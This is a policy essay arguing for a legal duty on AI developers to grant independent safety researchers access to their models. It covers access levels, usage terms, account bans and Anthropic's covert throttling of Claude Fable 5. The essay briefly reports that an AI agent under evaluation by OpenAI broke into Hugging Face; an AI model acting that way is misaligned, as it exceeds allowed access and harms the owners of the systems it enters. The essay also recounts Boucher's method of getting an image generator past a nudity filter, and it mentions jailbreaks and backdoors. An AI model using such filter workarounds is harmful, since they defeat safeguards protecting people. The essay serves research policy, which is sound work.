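# A legal duty for AI developers to give independent safety researchers access

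## How outsiders test AI models and what the developer controls

Independent AI safety researchers test AI models whose developer does not employ, choose or direct them. They try to make a model give dangerous instructions, leak private data or mislead its users, which specialists call red teaming, and they usually publish what they find. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, on their own servers. Outsiders can test such a model only through an account, and the company can suspend or limit the account or give it worse answers.

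Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) urges policymakers to protect people who do this work in good faith, meaning roughly that they look for flaws and take care not to cause harm. One form of protection would be a legal duty on developers not to ban these people or give them worse service than other customers get. Developers might also have to accept them as customers. Telephone companies and electric utilities have long had duties of this general kind.

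The account matters because the developer of a closed model sells its answers but keeps its weights, the very large set of numbers that makes up the model. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model. Customers instead type into an app, or have a program send text through an application programming interface (API), and receive text back. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) contrasts this with older technologies. Anyone can use a search engine without an account, and posts on many social media sites are open to view, but a chatbot's answers go only to the person who asked, so nobody can study a closed model just by watching from outside.

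Some developers publish their weights instead. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, and though the download may come with a licence, the developer cannot switch off, slow down or change a downloaded copy. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, notes that a local model does not depend on a commercial service staying in business. Researchers without the hardware can use shared facilities. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes two, one American and one European, that let them inspect the internals of popular open-weight models. It also judges closed models generally unsuitable for research that evaluates, compares or interprets models. That is a good reason to prefer open weights for basic science, but testing an open model does not show whether a particular closed product is safe,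 because the open model has different weights and none of that product's filters.

### What the developer controls

Marija, a hypothetical toxicologist in Malta, suspects that a chatbot refuses to explain in English how to poison someone but will explain it in Maltese. Her suspicion is reasonable, because Longpre and colleagues list weaknesses in languages with little training data among the flaws that outsiders have found in released models. She writes 500 questions. Because a model's answers vary from one try to the next, she asks each question ten times in each language, for a total of 10,000 queries.

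The developer's price determines whether Marija can afford this. In June 2026 Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $50 per million of output, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same base price for Fable 5.1 in September. If each question takes 200 tokens and each answer 800, she pays $420. Rare failures cost far more to find. If a model gives the dangerous answer with probability *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 tries therefore requires about 30,000 tries, which cost $1,260 for a single question and $630,000 for all 500 in Maltese alone.

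She also has to work within rate limits. OpenAI caps requests and tokens per minute and per day. The caps apply to a whole organization rather than to each user, and OpenAI moves organizations into tiers with higher caps as their total credit purchases grow. It also approves a monthly usage limit for each organization, and reaching a higher tier does not by itself give access to every model. OpenAI uses these limits to stop abuse, share capacity fairly and manage load. Throttling means serving one user more slowly, less often or with worse answers than comparable users, so a limit that applies equally to everyone in a tier is not throttling. For a study of Marija's size, the ordinary limits are probably only a nuisance. The political scientists' guide reports classifying 2,000 events with each of five hosted models in about 77 minutes, after its author had written code to handle failed requests.

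Filters have a larger effect on what Marija can learn. Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a rival. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user so. The company said that fewer than 5% of sessions were affected, but that most biology and chemistry requests would go to the weaker model. Marija's questions about poisons would therefore mostly have tested the classifier and Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 also gave degraded answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. Longpre and colleagues observe that when a system refuses a question, an outsider often cannot tell whether the refusal came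 from a filter, the model itself or the app's interface.

The developer also decides how long each version stays available. OpenAI offers snapshots on its *GPT-6 Astra* page that let customers stay with one fixed version, but snapshots do not last forever. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) describes a hypothetical study that queries an OpenAI model in April 2026, when OpenAI has already scheduled the model to shut down on October 23. After that date, nobody outside the company could repeat the study.

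Consumer apps are harder to test than APIs. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) describe trying to find out whether health chatbots answer different kinds of patients differently. They built simulated users who varied in location, browsing context and beliefs, but they could not tell which of these signals the apps used, and they could not reset a session to a clean start. Terms of service, rate limits and bot detection hindered large-scale testing, and the models changed without version numbers that outsiders could trace. Testing through the API would have been easier, but it might have missed the behavior they were studying, because an app can add its own memory, personalization and safety layers. The paper describes these obstacles but reports no measurements, so it cannot show how common they are.

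All of this testing is also subject to the developer's contract. A company's usage policy forbids many legal inputs, including Marija's, and breaching the policy breaches the terms of service, which the company can enforce by closing the account or going to court. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) finds that terms typically grow stricter over time and that some models' terms already block academic testing in sensitive fields such as police interviews. Anthropic's terms for Fable 5 also require the company to keep all traffic for 30 days for safety purposes, so it holds a copy of any test that outsiders run on the model.

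Sometimes the government, not the developer, decides who can use a model. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI at first restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the US administration had approved. Earlier that month, Anthropic had taken Fable 5 offline to comply with a directive against its use by foreign nationals. Marija would have lost her access that day, and a legal duty on Anthropic would not have preserved it unless the law also bound the government.

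### Levels of access

Prompting the public product is the shallowest kind of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes the deeper kinds in terms borrowed from software testing, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) develops those terms in more detail.

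| Access | What the tester can use | Safety question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public product (black-box) | Prompts and answers, with every filter on | What will the product do for an ordinary user or a persistent attacker? |
| Fewer safeguards (still black-box) | A version without training to refuse, filters off, the model's written-out reasoning | What could the model do if the safeguards failed? |
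| Grey-box | Probabilities of each possible next token, some internal signals, fine-tuning on the tester's own data | How likely is a rare failure, and what can a little retraining bring out? |
| White-box | Weights, internal activations, gradients | Does the model have abilities or habits that no prompt has revealed? |
| Internal records ("outside-the-box") | Training data, methods, the developer's own test results | Did the developer do what it says it did? |

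Ordinary prompting can prove that a flaw exists, which makes it better evidence than its place at the top of the table suggests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this level of access, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being tested and because a tester can query an AI system over and over, which she could hardly do with a company's hiring managers. If Marija gets a usable poisoning recipe in Maltese, the safeguards have failed, whatever the developer's documents say. Failing to get one tells her little, because the number of possible prompts is vast and Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards) and backdoors (behavior that a secret trigger sets off). They also warn that a developer who knows the test questions can patch those answers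 without fixing the underlying fault.

Testing a model with its safeguards removed lets researchers tell whether it is unable to answer or is refusing to. Companies already sell this kind of access to customers they choose. For example, Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, but with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic first offered it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

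Grey-box access makes the rate of rare failures easier to estimate, because a tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate roughly how often it would give a certain answer without waiting for that answer to appear. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can bring out dangerous abilities that the model doesn't usually show. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and reserve the white-box label for access that also lets testers rewrite the training objective. OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning of GPT-6 Astra.

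A tester with full white-box access can compute which small changes to an input most increase the model's chance of giving a forbidden answer, and can look inside the model for signs of deception, for example. The tester could also steal the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage that risk by letting testers run their analyses on the company's own servers, so that the weights never leave. Access to the model does not include access to the company's internal records, so even a tester with all the weights cannot see which test results the company left out of its report.

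### Who does the testing

How much access a tester gets depends largely on her relationship to the developer. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) distinguishes "second party" researchers, whom the developer authorizes and helps, from "third party" researchers, who are fully independent. Marija is a third party who gets the same access as any customer, and nobody at the company chose her question.

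Invited evaluators, such as the testing organizations METR and Apollo Research, often see a model before its release, under an agreement whose terms the developer sets. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. In December 2026, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its access partway through a joint pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

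An appointed auditor uses non-public information to check a company's claims and practices against a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that such audits cover the whole organization, including models that a company uses only internally. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that California must set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and that unregistered people may not do "covered" audits after that date. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so someone who only sends prompts to a public chatbot is probably not doing one.

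State authority does not guarantee government testers access to a model. The UK's AI Security Institute has typically tested models before release. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to a *Politico* report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

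Auditors and governments can look deeper than Marija can, which raises the question of what her testing adds. Brundage and colleagues accept that testing without privileged access has value, but they expect it to matter less over time, partly because companies may keep their most dangerous systems in-house and partly because more capable models may deceive their testers. Longpre and colleagues argue that company teams and their chosen partners are too few, and too similar, to anticipate how people around the world will use a product. Both views can be right, since an auditor with access to every internal document may still not think to test a model in Maltese.

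### Four possible duties

A law meant to help Marija could forbid the developer from suing her, forbid it from banning or throttling her, require it to accept her as a customer, or require it to open its internal systems to her. People often call all four "access", though each would help her in a different way.

Suppose first that the developer may not sue, a protection Longpre and colleagues call a legal safe harbor. Marija can then publish her Maltese results without being sued for breach of contract. But the developer can still close her account on the third day of testing, when she has 4,000 of the 10,000 answers she needs. She would also lose access to the model for all her other work.

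A rule against bans and throttling, known as a technical safe harbor, would let Marija finish her test. The company could not suspend her for asking about poisons in good faith, or quietly send her to a weaker model because it had recognized her as a tester. But if every customer who asks about chemistry gets Opus 4.8, she would have no claim to anything better under a rule against unequal treatment. Longpre and colleagues would go somewhat further and shield researchers' accounts from moderation as well as suspension.

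Neither protection helps her if she has no account. A company that disliked her last paper could turn down her next application, and a company that could no longer ban researchers would have a stronger motive to screen them before giving them accounts. A duty to serve would require the developer to sell to her at its posted price once she met reasonable conditions, such as proving her identity and paying her bills, though it would not have to give her free credit. Whether Anthropic would have to sell her Mythos 5 is much less clear, because it offers that model only to partners it has vetted, and the answer depends on whether a toxicologist in Malta counts as similar to them. The duty to serve also depends on the rule against throttling, since a company could otherwise accept her and then serve her so badly that the test was worthless. The case for a legal duty of access therefore rests mainly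 on these two obligations together.

Opening internal systems would make the most difference to Marija and put the most burden on the developer. She could run her Maltese questions through the classifier alone, then through a version of the model without refusal training, to find out whether the classifier or the refusal training had failed. She could also check whether the company had ever tested Maltese. But she would be handling material that could help an attacker or a competitor, so the company would want to vet her, watch her work and bind her to secrecy, which would make her something close to an invited evaluator.

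## How companies have banned and throttled researchers

A law against banning or throttling researchers is useful only if companies sometimes do these things or researchers fear they will. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to cut off or restrict customers who test their safeguards without permission. It is much harder to establish how often any company has done this to someone testing in good faith, and the best-documented cases are not ideal examples for supporters of such a law.

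### What the contracts allow

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, forbid customers to use the company's services for "unsolicited safety testing" or for "circumventing our safeguards". Both appear under the heading "Protect people", in a list that also includes terrorism and weapons development. "Unsolicited safety testing" could conceivably refer to using ChatGPT to test somebody else's system, but the item next to it suggests that OpenAI means testing its own. If so, the ban covers independent researchers almost by definition, because they test without the developer's invitation.

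OpenAI does allow "model evaluation and benchmarking", in a passage about using its models to train competing ones, but it defines neither evaluation nor safety testing. Marija, the toxicologist in Malta, would presumably be evaluating GPT-6 Astra if she measured how well it translates Maltese, but she would probably be doing unsolicited safety testing if she asked it in Maltese how to poison someone. OpenAI may make exceptions for "specific partners", case by case, based on who the partner is and what safeguards it has. It gives national security work as an example.

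Anthropic requires researchers to get permission, which in practice may not differ much from OpenAI's requirement that they be invited. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars customers from bypassing a model's guardrails, such as by jailbreaking it, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". An exception for security research covers systems that the researcher owns, systems whose owner has agreed, and official bug bounty programs, so it mostly helps people who use Claude to test other software. Anthropic also invites users to email it about harmful outputs. Marija may therefore report a poisoning recipe that she comes across, but she needs authorization to bypass the safeguards in search of one.

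She could apply for looser filters. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program give approved customers "adjusted safeguards", and a toxicologist might well qualify for the second. This would help her if she wanted Claude's assistance with toxicology, but it would be much less useful for her Maltese study, because she wants to know what the public gets with the standard safeguards.

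The two companies also set different thresholds for acting against a customer. Anthropic may "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access" if it suspects a violation. Its threshold seems to have been higher before. *Anthropic Usage Policy*, an entry on the terms-tracking website ConductAtlas, quotes an earlier version in which Anthropic would act if it learned that a customer had broken the rules. Anthropic used the same wording in its January 2026 enforcement report. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* records that the newer version also added warnings to the list of penalties, so the change did not entirely disadvantage customers.

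People who use Claude through the app also accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which let the company close an account without notice or a refund if it believes the user has broken the terms. Anthropic can also end a paid subscription for any other reason, but then it refunds the unused part of the fee. The terms forbid conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to harm of any type, "including reputational harms". A truthful paper showing that Claude gives out poisoning recipes would presumably harm Anthropic's reputation. The clause contains no exception for researchers, though Anthropic may not have had them in mind when it wrote it.

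Under its *Terms of Use* (2026), OpenAI can suspend users if they break the rules, if the law requires it, or if their use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else". As a resident of Malta, Marija would get a better contract. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI promises to judge these matters "reasonably and objectively" and to make reasonable efforts to warn people before closing their accounts, though with broad exceptions. She could also go to her local court, whereas American users have to go to arbitration unless they opt out in time. But the European terms incorporate the same usage policies, so her questions about poisons would still be a breach. They also cover only the consumer services. The API, which she would need for 10,000 queries, has a separate business agreement that also forbids customers to bypass OpenAI's safety mitigations.

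Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises a banned researcher much of an explanation. OpenAI says in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) that it "may notify" users of its reasons and "may reassess" a decision if they appeal, and that people who misuse the complaints process could face further action. Anthropic has an appeal form, which users can reach only by logging in with the banned account, and it apologizes for slow replies in *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Neither company commits in these documents to a deadline or an outside reviewer, so a researcher with a conference paper due in three weeks would be unwise to count on an appeal.

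Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on how much rule-breaking occurs across the whole account, so if Marija shared an account with her department, her poison questions would count against colleagues who were using Claude to tidy spreadsheets. It can also put an organization on hold while leaving each member's own account in good standing.

### The comparison of March 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies in March 2024 and found less process than this. They covered the companies' main systems at the time, such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The columns below show whether each company described how it enforced its usage policy, whether it gave users any justification when it blocked a request, and whether it had an appeals process.

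| Company, March 2024 | Described its enforcement | Gave some justification | Had an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | Partly | No |
| Inflection | No | Partly | Yes |
| Midjourney | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

No company did all three. The "partly" entries for Google and Inflection are generous, because both companies offered only a general explanation and did not tell the user what was wrong with a particular prompt.

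Meta's row looks worse than it was for researchers, since they could download Llama 2 without an account. The licence still gave Meta some power over them. For example, a user lost the right to the model if its outputs became part of an intellectual property lawsuit. Cohere had no appeals process, but its row leaves out that it expressly allowed customers to stress-test its API and mount adversarial attacks, as long as they reported harmful outputs immediately and used them only to document the results responsibly. Of the seven companies, Cohere gave the clearest permission for the work Marija wants to do. This shows that a company can write such a permission without much trouble, though Cohere was a smaller target for misuse than OpenAI.

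Appeals have improved since then. Bai (2023), in *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts*, reports that OpenAI added its mechanism in November 2023, when it also prohibited users from circumventing its security measures. OpenAI now at least mentions giving reasons. Anthropic had no appeal mechanism in the 2024 comparison, but by the first half of 2025 it was counting the appeals it received.

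The rules on whether outsiders may test safeguards have not changed in the same way. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and others prohibited the jailbreaks and similar exploits that much published safety research depends on. OpenAI and Anthropic still prohibit them in 2026. Some companies have made safe-harbor commitments, which are promises not to punish certain kinds of research, but these are exceptions to a general ban.

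Longpre and colleagues thought that OpenAI was often lax in enforcing its rules. Under its terms, however, OpenAI can still enforce a provision that it has previously left unenforced, so being left alone for years does not give researchers a right to continue.

### The bans on record

Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. They give no numbers and withhold most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, which is understandable because a banned researcher may still hope to get her account back. As a result, readers cannot check whether a given suspension was a response to research, a false alarm by an automated filter, or a reasonable reaction to something else the researcher did.

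They describe one case, that of the artist Reid Southen. He tested Midjourney's text-to-image system and found what he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called a "visual plagiarism problem", meaning that it produced images that closely resembled other people's work. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly, without warning or justification. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open a new account.

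Midjourney also changed its terms of service. In the December 2023 version, the company warns anyone who knowingly infringes intellectual property and costs Midjourney money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues treat this as an attempt to deter research into copyright. The wording addresses people who infringe, whom a company has good reason to deter. But it also covers researchers, because they can't test whether an image generator copies protected work without asking it for images that may turn out to be copies.

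Southen's case is strong evidence in some respects. He is named, he published his findings, and several suspensions in a row are hard to explain as a glitch. But he co-wrote the paper by Longpre and colleagues, so this is his side of the story. The paper is also slightly inconsistent because it cites his work when describing suspensions without any opportunity to appeal, but lists Midjourney among the companies that had an appeals process. And he was studying copyright, which most people would not call AI safety.

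In *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming*, Boucher told the US Copyright Office that he had found a way to make a major image generator produce nude images of people without their consent. Its filters blocked the word "nude", but he could get around them by asking for an innocent scene such as a "beach party" and then requesting variations of the result. A malicious user could probably have done the same with an uploaded photograph of a real person. The company had no program or private channel for reporting such flaws, so Boucher published his findings.

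For two weeks, the company took no action against Boucher. After a journalist reproduced the flaw and wrote an article about it, the company immediately suspended his account without explanation or any possibility of appeal. A second journalist later found that the flaw was still there. Boucher gave up the project. He would have needed a second account to check whether the company had fixed the flaw, and he had learned that getting around a suspension might expose him to a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against breaking technical locks on copyrighted works.

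The timing suggests that the company was reacting to bad publicity rather than to the testing. But it may have learned about the testing only from the article, and then enforced its rules as it would have against anyone. An outsider cannot tell which happened. Either way, the company removed the person who had found the flaw before fixing it, which did nothing for the people whose photographs were at risk. Boucher does not name the company, so it is unclear whether his case is one of the anonymous ones that Longpre and colleagues had heard about.

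### Claude Fable 5 and hidden weakening

People know when they have been banned, but in June 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy of giving some users worse answers without telling them. Its model Claude Fable 5 openly passed requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. For requests about frontier AI development, however, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Anthropic used "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that were "not visible to the user", according to the system card, the 319-page safety document it published with the model (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

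Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing AI systems. It argued in the card that enforcing the restriction through safeguards "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

The reaction was quick and mostly hostile. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to a cutting-edge model so underhandedly, and described Anthropic as anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the policy lent credibility to people who say that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's, so the frontier would still advance and Anthropic would have more power over it.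 Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about people who build AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research.

Within about a day, Anthropic apologized for having "made the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 and that API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. It kept the restriction itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company defended the restriction on national security grounds, saying foreign adversaries could otherwise use Claude to optimize their own AI chips.

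Anthropic's explanation for the secrecy is worth considering, because any company that throttled in secret would probably give a similar one. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target a hidden one more narrowly, with very few false alarms, and release the model sooner. Visible safeguards are indeed easier to probe, since someone who sees each time he trips a filter can keep rewording his request until it gets through. But the same is true of filters on biology and hacking, where the immediate dangers are surely greater, and Anthropic had made those visible from the first day.

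Anthropic was targeting AI development, not safety testing as such, and the episode was mainly about competitors, like its earlier decision to cut off the coding company Windsurf. Nothing suggests that Anthropic singled out people studying whether Fable 5 was dangerous. Some safety researchers may still have been affected, because training a model to be more honest requires much of the same code as making it more powerful, and a classifier may not be able to tell the two apart. It is not known how many such requests the classifier caught.

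The episode is relevant to the question of a legal duty because it shows that a leading company was able and willing to degrade its answers selectively and in secret. Critics learned of the practice from Anthropic's own system card. A company that didn't disclose it might have continued for much longer.

### Why hidden throttling spoils a test

Suppose that a tester wants to know how often a model can complete some dangerous task, and that the true answer is 60%. When the developer degrades an answer, the model succeeds only 30% of the time. If the developer secretly degrades 20% of the answers, the tester will measure

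0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%.

If it degrades 80% of them, she will measure

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%.

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring, so hidden throttling makes the model look safer than it is. A filter meant to slow down competitors would have this effect even if nobody at the company intended it.

She cannot correct the figure afterwards, because her one measurement depends on three unknown quantities: the true success rate, the degraded success rate and the share of answers that the developer degraded. A score of 54% could come from the model described above, from a model whose answers were not degraded and that succeeds 54% of the time, or from a model with a true success rate of 90% whose developer makes 40% of its answers fail.

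Asking more questions does not help. With 10,000 independent tries, the 95% margin of error around a score of 54% is about one percentage point, so the tester would report with great confidence that the true rate is between 53% and 55%. Degradation also distorts comparisons between companies. If a second company's model really succeeds 50% of the time and that company gives testers the undegraded model, it will look more dangerous than the first company's model at 36%.

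A researcher could check whether a company is throttling her by sending the same questions from a second account that does not look like a researcher's. If the first account scores 36% and the second 60%, about 65 questions on each would usually be enough to reveal the gap. To tell 54% from 60%, she would need roughly 1,100 on each. But Anthropic forbids customers to create multiple accounts to avoid detection, so she would risk a ban by running the test. The test also works only if the developer degrades answers based on who is asking. Anthropic's hidden safeguard on Fable 5 depended on what the user asked for, so both accounts would have received the same weakened answers and she would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

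For the same reason, the 0.03% figure understates how much the policy could have distorted some tests. If a tester's questions had been a random sample of all Fable 5 traffic, the policy would have lowered her score by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. But a tester measuring how well Fable 5 could help build a more powerful AI would have asked almost entirely about the restricted subject. The safeguard might have degraded nearly all of her answers, and her score could have come out close to 30% instead of 60%. A hidden error of that size would have mattered because how good models are at AI research is one of the more important things for outsiders to know.

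Visible throttling is much easier for testers to handle than hidden throttling. If the developer marks each degraded answer, the tester can set those answers aside. Of 1,000 tries she might lose 200 and find 480 successes among the other 800, which gives her the correct 60%. That works only if the developer degrades answers at random, but filters catch the requests that look most dangerous, where the model may also be most capable. Suppose it would succeed on 90% of the 200 flagged tries and on 52.5% of the rest. The true rate is still 60%, but she will measure 52.5%. She can still report which fifth of her test is missing.

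So a rule that only required companies to disclose throttling would prevent the worst errors with fairly small drawbacks, including the one Anthropic raised about probing. But it would not give Marija the answers the filter blocked.

### Filters that stop everyone

In July 2026, visible filters hindered the response to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The intruder turned out to be an AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating. According to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an article on the blog of disclose.io, which promotes policies for reporting software flaws, Hugging Face's responders first tried to analyze the attack with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety guardrails blocked them. They then ran the analysis on an open-weight model on their own machines.

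The responders were investigating a crime scene, not testing a model, and no company had closed their accounts or singled them out. Anyone who pasted in the same material would presumably have been refused too, so this was not throttling, and a rule against it would not have helped them.

The case does show why companies have trouble recognizing good intentions through an API. The article quotes draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology acknowledging that a company may not easily distinguish security research from an attacker's misuse "without additional context". The logs of a break-in look much the same whether a defender or the intruder is reading them, and a list of 500 questions about poisons is not much easier to judge. Some bans on researchers are therefore probably honest mistakes, and companies could make fewer of them if they knew who was asking.

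It also shows the value of having an alternative model. Hugging Face could switch to an open one because any sufficiently capable model could read the logs. Marija would not have that option because she is testing one company's chatbot.

### How good the evidence is

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, which might seem to be the obvious place to look for banned researchers.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals that succeeded |
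|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | – | – |

The three rows come, in order, from Anthropic's reports of August 2025 and January 2026 and its update of July 2026. Bans rose almost eightfold from the second period to the third. About 3% of appeals succeeded in each half of 2025.

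None of this shows much about researchers, because Anthropic does not count them separately. It also bans people for reasons such as opening accounts from unsupported countries, and most of the millions banned are probably nothing like Marija. Even a scandalous number of bans on safety researchers, say 1,000 in the first half of 2026, would have been less than 0.01% of the total. The low success rate of appeals could mean that Anthropic's bans are nearly always right or that its reviewers seldom change their minds, and most banned users never appeal.

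The remaining evidence is testimony, which Longpre and colleagues drew from informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues and call an "imperfect sample". They spoke to people who had chosen to do safety research, so they missed people who had been scared off by the rules or had never had access. This would make the problem look smaller than it is. Other biases would make it look larger, because people who have lost an account are more likely to talk about it than people whom the company left alone, and the paper was written to argue for safe harbors.

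They worry most about research that nobody does, because it leaves no trace. They describe colleagues who wait to see what happens to the first person to try something, who study mild attacks instead of offensive ones, or who share their findings only with close friends. The clearest individual example is Boucher, who stopped testing and wrote that he would not have published his results if he had known about the legal risk.

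It is hard to say how common this is. Longpre and colleagues note that much of the testing they know of focuses on Meta's Llama models, partly because no one can lose an account over a downloaded model. But researchers also like Llama because they can inspect its weights, so their choice is only weak evidence that they fear suspension. The same paper cites dozens of studies that broke the safeguards of released models, including some that removed them through the companies' own APIs. The threat of suspension therefore did not stop adversarial research altogether, but it may have stopped some or pushed it toward safer topics. No one has measured how much.

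The documented cases also do not fit the proposed law well. Southen and Boucher were both testing image generators. The Fable 5 and Hugging Face episodes did involve frontier models, but in one the company was targeting AI developers, and in the other its filters did not target any particular group. The law's central case is a frontier developer banning someone for testing its language model in good faith. The evidence for this consists of reports about OpenAI and Anthropic that Longpre and colleagues passed on without names, details or numbers. They are credible and had little reason to invent the reports, so such bans have probably happened, but the number is unknown.

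Better evidence would be easy to collect. Anthropic already has a form for appeals and counts them. It could add a question about whether the account holder had been doing research, and publish the answers along with the outcomes. That would give at least a first estimate of how many researchers it bans, though some people would lie on the form and the count would still leave out researchers who never dared to start.

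## Who counts as a good-faith researcher and who decides

Anyone who loses an account for asking a chatbot about poisons can say it was for research. A law protecting researchers therefore needs a definition of good faith and someone to apply it. The usual starting point comes from computer security, where companies and hackers have argued for years over how to tell helpful hackers from intruders.

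### The Justice Department's definition

In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The policy gives researchers no enforceable rights. According to *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the department borrowed its definition of good-faith research from the Register of Copyrights, who runs the US Copyright Office. The definition has four conditions, which the table applies to a hacker testing a router and to Marija's study of poison questions in Maltese.

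| Condition | The hacker | Marija |
|---|---|---|
| Access "solely for purposes of good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction" | He breaks in to see whether he can, and reads nobody's mail | She asks for recipes to count how often she gets one |
| The target is "a security flaw or vulnerability" | He finds a way past the password | She fails, unless a harmful answer counts as a flaw |
| Work done in a way "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public" | He uses his own router | She stores the recipes offline and leaves them out of her paper |
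| Results used "primarily to promote the security or safety" of such devices or services, or of their users | He tells the manufacturer, then publishes | She tells the developer, then publishes the failure rates |

"Solely" is stricter than it looks, because few people do anything for only one reason. For example, a graduate student who breaks into a router for research also wants a degree. "Primarily" is looser and lets the results serve other purposes. Because of the word "designed", a researcher who takes sensible precautions can still qualify after an accident, and a reckless one does not qualify even if nobody is hurt.

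The definition is partly circular, since it explains good-faith research as testing in good faith. The department's one clear example of bad faith is looking for flaws in order to extort money from the owner. It tells prosecutors to consult its computer crime specialists about applying the policy in particular cases.

A researcher can meet these conditions without a degree, an employer or permission from the computer's owner, and she doesn't have to avoid offending the owner. IBM's (2025) safe harbor policy also protects the company, requiring researchers to avoid harm to individuals, the public "and IBM". That is reasonable if it means not crashing IBM's servers. But an AI company could count bad publicity as harm, as Anthropic's consumer terms already do, and then any critical paper would be in bad faith. Longpre and colleagues want companies to promise not to limit research on the grounds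 that it may go against their interests.

### From security flaws to harmful answers

Most people would agree that a way past a password is a flaw, but an AI model's answer about poisons could be either a flaw or legitimate teaching about toxicology. Longpre and colleagues extend the definition of a flaw to any unwanted behavior that the company's usage policy normally disallows. This works well because researchers mostly need protection when they do things the company forbids.

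HackerOne, which runs programs that pay hackers for reporting flaws, launched its own version for AI in January 2026. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the Justice Department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* drops the word "solely" from that language and covers testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". Companies can choose whether to adopt it.

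Neither version clearly covers tests of what a model can do when it works as intended. If Claude Fable 5 turned out to be very good at building more powerful AI, Anthropic might see that as a selling point, but outsiders would still have good reason to measure it. A law should therefore mention dangerous capabilities as well as flaws.

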